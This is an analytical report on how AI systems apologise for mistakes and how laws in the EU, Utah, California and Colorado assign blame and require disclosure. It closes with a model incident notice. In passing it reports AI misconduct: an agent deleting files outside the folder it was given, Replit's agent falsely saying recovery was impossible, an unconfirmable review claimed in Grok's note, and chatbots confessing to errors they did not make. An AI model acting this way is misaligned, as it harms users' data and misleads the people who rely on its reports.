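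The company was still judging its own conduct, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the transcripts and interview employees. In all three accounts the company chose deliberately how to divide the fault, as anyone writing an incident report must. Its motives are harder to know, but a firm that wanted only to protect its product would have had little reason to replace the July account with a less flattering one.

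### Company rules on self-description

AI companies also write general rules for how their models should behave, and these can affect millions of conversations. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety. Anthropic leaves open whether Claude has feelings and lets it express any it may have where appropriate. Claude's message to William Baude, in which it blamed the loss of his notes on "my own carelessness", is consistent with this approach, but the constitution may not have caused it.

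The constitution also says that Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions, but users may not know that Anthropic is involved. An operator can give Claude another name and have it avoid confirming which model it is, although Claude must not deny being Claude. A customer could therefore receive an apology from a web-hosting company's "Ava" and never learn who developed the model.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, listed protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Most companies have this goal, but it is awkward for a system that may have to tell a customer that the company's product has failed, since admitting this can damage the company's reputation. The same version said models should not make confident claims about whether they had subjective experience.

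OpenAI has since revised the document, and reorganised it in October 2026. According to the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new text is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, and drops much of the earlier style guidance. With fewer rules about wording, the form of an apology will depend more on the model's judgment, so researchers would have to test models to learn how they describe their mistakes.

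Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, deals mainly with conduct that might require an apology. Under the draft, models should fail at a task if they can complete it only by getting around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman argued in August 2025, as head of Microsoft AI, that AI systems should not claim emotions such as guilt or shame. A model that followed this principle could report deleting a file, but could not claim to feel guilty about it.

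Anthropic's approach is closest to the view that AI systems should accept some of the blame, and Suleyman's to the view that the blame should go to people and companies. A model could follow either approach after a serious mistake and still fail its user, because it could take ownership or avoid false remorse without telling her where to send a claim.

### Saying "I was wrong"

It can be useful for a chatbot to say "I was wrong", though people who dislike human-like machines might want to ban the sentence. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had displayed a second message an hour after its first: "I was wrong about bereavement fares. You have to apply before you travel." Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare straight away or decided not to fly. The "I" would only have indicated which answer to disregard, and the airline would still have been responsible for the mistake.

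"My earlier answer was wrong" would work just as well and sounds less like a confession. Cohn and colleagues' study of "I" and the game with the apologetic character Sam suggest that the difference may not matter much. But neither study involved a real loss or tested whether users would still complain to the company.

The greater danger is in what follows the admission. Replit's agent gave an emotion as its reason and made a false statement about recovery, while Grok's note described a review by xAI that nobody could confirm. A system should state a cause only if a log or other record supports it, and should make promises for the company only if the company has authorised them. When the error may have cost someone money, the message should also tell them who is responsible for putting it right. The airline's chatbot might have displayed:

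> My earlier answer about bereavement fares was wrong. Air Canada is responsible for the information on this website. If you booked a flight because of that answer, you can ask for a refund here.

A company's lawyers may object that this is an admission. In Moffatt's case it would have done the airline little harm, because the chatbot's answer and the page it linked to contradicted each other, and Rivers based his finding on that contradiction. A quick correction might even have prevented the loss. The objection is stronger when the cause is uncertain or the damages could be large. The message could then report the error and give a company contact, but leave the question of fault to an investigation.

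Training a system to admit mistakes can also lead it to admit mistakes it did not make. Voinea and colleagues note that chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, so an agent may confess when an angry customer accuses it of deleting a file, whether or not it did. A false confession would mislead the customer and could hide a fault in another company's software. A developer could test for this by accusing its agent of deletions that the log shows it did not make, and counting how often it apologises.

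## Rules on disclosure and on who must answer for harm

Most disclosure rules for AI only require a company to say that its product is AI. A user harmed by the product also needs to know who built and runs it, and what it did. A company can easily disclose one of these three things and leave out the others.

Readers of Grok's apology could see that a chatbot had written it, but they couldn't tell whether anyone at xAI was reviewing the failure. In the file-deletion example, the customer already knows that she is using an AI agent, but she wouldn't learn from an AI notice that a separate laboratory built the model, or that the agent left the test folder through a shortcut.

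### What the EU makes companies tell users

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people are clearly told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, does not require companies to say who developed the underlying model or to explain a failure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU has postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, left Article 50 largely unchanged.

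The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the notice should help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust in it. These aims mostly concern how people use a system before anything goes wrong. The guidelines are not binding. In July 2026 the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready.

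The disclosure rules are fairly strict about the form of the notice. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains that a company can't bury the notice in the terms and conditions, rely on the word "assistant", or put up a general banner saying that the website's services use AI. Companion apps and systems that give financial, legal or health advice may have to repeat the notice during a conversation. A code assistant available only to professional developers may not need one, because its users know what it is.

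The guidelines come closest to requiring a company notice in their guidance on agents. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting, partly because of "accountability for the consequences". This would help a hotel clerk who gets a message from a stranger's booking agent. It might not help the hosting company's customer, because the agent that tidied her folder was arguably acting on her behalf, so the notice could name only her. Agents should also identify themselves at key steps, such as when a user authorises an action, but an approval screen could identify the agent without listing the files it is about to delete.

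The customer may not learn about the laboratory either. Under the Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. If the hosting company sells the agent under its own brand, the hosting company must give the notice. Article 50 does not explicitly apply to the general-purpose model inside the agent.

### Laws that take away an excuse

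Utah and California also have rules for companies that blame their AI when accused of wrongdoing. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), anyone accused of violating the state's consumer protection laws cannot use as a defence that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The rule covers only the laws that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces.

Utah also requires a business to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI, but only if they clearly ask. People in licensed occupations who use AI for high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical advice, must disclose it even if nobody asks. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. A business can avoid penalties under these disclosure rules if its system identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout. But the business could still break consumer protection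 law if, for example, its clearly labelled chatbot invented a refund policy.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to civil lawsuits more generally. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. It also notes that plaintiffs must still prove their case. The law therefore probably would not have changed the result of many past cases.

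Two business groups feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows such evidence. The hosting company could not argue in a Californian court that its agent had acted on its own, but it could still present a log entry of the customer clicking "approve". Losing the first defence gives companies' lawyers more reason to argue that the user was at fault.

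### Colorado's rules for developers and operators

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, comes closest to requiring all three notices, but it covers only software that materially influences decisions about people's education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The operator must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the operator has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also offer a simple way to find out the software's name, version and developer. People can then ask for corrections to their data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision.

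The law also requires courts in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination to divide liability between developers and operators according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the operator used the software in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law creates no new way to assign part of the liability to the person who suffered the discrimination.

A developer generally can't use a contract to make an operator pay for the developer's own discrimination, and the same is true in reverse. This restriction matters because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, companies can otherwise negotiate who bears the cost of a malfunction. A powerful developer could make a small operator bear all of it, and would then have less reason to fix its software.

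Individuals cannot sue over a missing notice. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, explains that the attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. The bill does not give this correction period to companies that break the rules knowingly or repeatedly.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law on May 14, 2026, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a federal lawsuit had already led to a halt in enforcement of the AI law this one replaces.

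### Paying without proof of carelessness

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as an example of strict liability, though an injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, but the Directive does not require companies to notify users of incidents.

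The Directive also covers lost data only if the owner did not use the data for professional purposes. A customer who lost family photographs might have a claim, but one who lost her online shop's files would have to rely on other law. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

| Law | Does it change who pays? | Does it change what users learn? | Status in early December 2026 |
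|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | Yes, that they are dealing with AI | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| Utah's generative AI law | Somewhat, by removing an excuse | Yes, that they are dealing with AI, in some cases only if they ask | In force |
| California's AB 316 | Somewhat, by removing an excuse | No | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes, in discrimination cases | Yes, including the software's role and, on request, its developer | Due on January 1, 2027 |
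| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes | Only through evidence in court | Covers products marketed from December 9, 2026 |

None of these laws would require the hosting company to tell its customer what the agent had done to her files.

### Whether notices change what users think

There is little direct evidence on how a notice that AI is being used, or a warning that it can make mistakes, affects whom users blame. A warning might usefully reduce users' trust in a system, but it might also make them blame themselves more if they relied on it.

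Nguyen and colleagues found that a true statement about the AI's legal status triggered blame leakage among mock jurors. This suggests that telling users a system is only a machine may not be enough to make them think of the company.

An accurate notice can also fail to protect someone. In *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, Subramanian (2026) notes that, according to the lawsuit by Sewell Setzer's mother, Character.AI was displaying its disclaimer at the time, in small text. She asks what should protect people who already know they are talking to AI. One case can't show how often notices help, and nobody knows whether a more prominent one would have helped Setzer.

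Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a guide for designers, recommends always displaying the warning "AI-generated content may be incorrect. Check for accuracy." The same warning appears under right and wrong answers, so it does not help users decide which answers to check. The guide also recommends showing sources and prompting users to verify an answer before they act on it, which gives them something to check. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a list of the files it is about to delete.

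Disclaimers may protect companies less in court than their lawyers hope. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, write that at American trials disclaimers "fade into the background" while jurors hear about the company's choices. This is the opinion of three lawyers, and it concerns only disputes that reach a jury. That excludes users who read "check for accuracy", blame themselves for the mistake and never sue.

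### Safety theatre

Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, object more broadly to relying on disclosure. They focus on harms from people's relationships with human-like AI, such as companion chatbots.

1. People who talk about "AI safety" treat these harms as malfunctions or user errors, and try to prevent them with technical improvements and disclosure.
2. But companies use human-like features to keep people engaged, because they profit from longer or more frequent conversations.
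3. The harm therefore grows out of the intended use and gets worse as users become more attached, which Maeda and Buening call "harm creep".
4. Giving the chatbot a safer and more agreeable personality may strengthen the attachment.
5. Meanwhile, users become responsible for protecting themselves.

They call the result "safety theater" and want outside monitoring and limits on companies' incentives to exploit attachment. The argument fits Character.AI's notice well, because the company told users that its characters were made up but kept offering characters that behaved as if they loved them. It also fits a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Policy Press reported that he told a US Senate hearing the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible". Adults may well want that freedom, but the remark leaves out what the company owes them when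 its product contributes to the harm.

The best reply is that a notice moves responsibility to users only if people accept it as an excuse, and lawmakers can refuse to. Under Colorado's law, compliance is no defence to breaking another law. Utah's law protects a business that identifies its AI, but only from penalties under the disclosure rules. Some notices also move responsibility towards the company, the opposite of what Maeda and Buening fear. If the hosting company admits that it let the agent delete anything in the account, the customer has better grounds for a complaint.

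Some harms do result from malfunctions. When an agent causes a loss by acting outside the folder it was supposed to tidy, the customer's attachment to the agent is not the cause, and a technical limit on its access would have prevented the loss. Maeda and Buening could accept this, since they are writing about relationships. Their objection remains strong for companion chatbots and for any product whose users never find out that the law would have rejected the company's excuse.

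### Whether fixed liability makes blame steering harmless

Even when the law makes a company liable for harm, whom its product leads users to blame can affect how much it pays, because it pays only those who claim. Suppose a faulty agent costs 1,000 customers $200 each, or $200,000 in total, and the company is liable for all of it. If the customers read a clear notice, 300 claim and the company pays $60,000. If they instead read "You approved this action", only 100 claim and it pays $20,000. If the fault would cost $40,000 to fix, fixing it saves the company money only in the first case.

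Public enforcement has a similar weakness. Colorado's attorney general will probably learn of many violations through complaints, and people who blame themselves are unlikely to complain.

When customers do sue, a jury may still have to divide the fault. Nguyen and colleagues explain that even a small share of fault can greatly affect the award. If a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, the usual rule of comparative negligence reduces the award to $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few American states retain, the victim gets nothing. In one of those states, a customer could lose her entire claim if a jury decided from a log entry that she was slightly careless.

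Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow change to the law that would make companies and users jointly and severally liable if they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the full award from any one of them. In the leaked-manuscript example, the author could collect the whole award from the operator even if the editor had no money. Under the third juror's division, that would be $75,000 instead of $30,000.

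The change would not protect the author from blame that moves to the author, because that blame would still reduce the award. It would also make an operator with 30% of the fault pay 75% of the loss, which many people would consider unfair unless the operator had been careless. In the file-deletion example, the customer is both user and victim, so any fault a jury assigns to her reduces her award. Joint liability would help her only if one of the two companies could not pay.

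Another approach is to treat an AI system's fault like an employee's. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. American courts do not currently let jurors assign a share of fault to an AI system. If they did, and then added that share to the operator's, blaming the machine would no longer help the operator in court.

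Blame steering does the least financial harm when victims receive payment without having to blame anyone. British insurers, for example, must compensate the victims of self-driving cars first and argue about fault later. A hosting company could similarly restore lost files and credit the customer's account before she complained. But it would still have a reason to discourage claims for further losses, such as a day's missed sales.

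### A model incident notice

A good notice should help a customer who reads only the first few lines, and let a customer who reads it all check the company's account. Colorado's rules are a useful model because they combine a plain explanation with a way to get more details and a human review. In the version below, the fictional Example Hosting runs the agent and Example AI built the model.

| What the notice says | What the line is for |
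|---|---|
| "At 14:05 today, Example Hosting's AI agent deleted 312 of your files. Of these, 290 were outside the test folder." | Tells the customer that software did it, who runs that software and how much she has lost, without presenting the agent as a culprit |
| "You can restore last night's backup here until April 2. It does not include changes you made today." | Helps her limit the loss, and promises only what staff have confirmed, unlike Replit's agent, which wrongly said that recovery was impossible |
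| "We are sorry. Example Hosting will handle your complaint, whoever turns out to be at fault." | Has a company apologise instead of the agent, and gives her someone who must answer before anyone has settled the question of blame |
| "You approved 'clean up test files'. The approval screen did not mention other files. View the screen as you saw it." | Lets her judge her own part, and stops the company from relying on the click while hiding what she agreed to |
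| "Example Hosting set the agent's permissions, which allowed it to delete anything in your account. Example AI built the model." | Identifies both companies and what each controlled, including the fact that is most embarrassing for the company writing the notice |
| "The agent reached the other files through a shortcut. We do not yet know why it followed the shortcut. We will write to you by March 17." | Separates what the log shows from what nobody knows, and gives a date by which the company must say more |
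| "To claim for lost files or work, use this form or call this number. A person will review your claim." | Makes complaining as easy as restoring files, and saves her from having to work out which company to pursue |
| "Download the agent's log and permissions. We will keep both for three years." | Gives her evidence for a dispute, and borrows the minimum period for which Colorado makes companies keep their records |
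| "If you disagree with our decision, you can go to this independent complaints service. Restoring your files does not affect your legal rights." | Prevents the company from having the last word on its own conduct, and stops her from thinking that she gave up a claim by clicking "restore" |

The company should use the same template when the customer seems to be at fault. If the approval screen had shown her a warning about the shortcut, the fourth line would state this and reproduce the warning exactly as it appeared. The claim form would stay in the same place.
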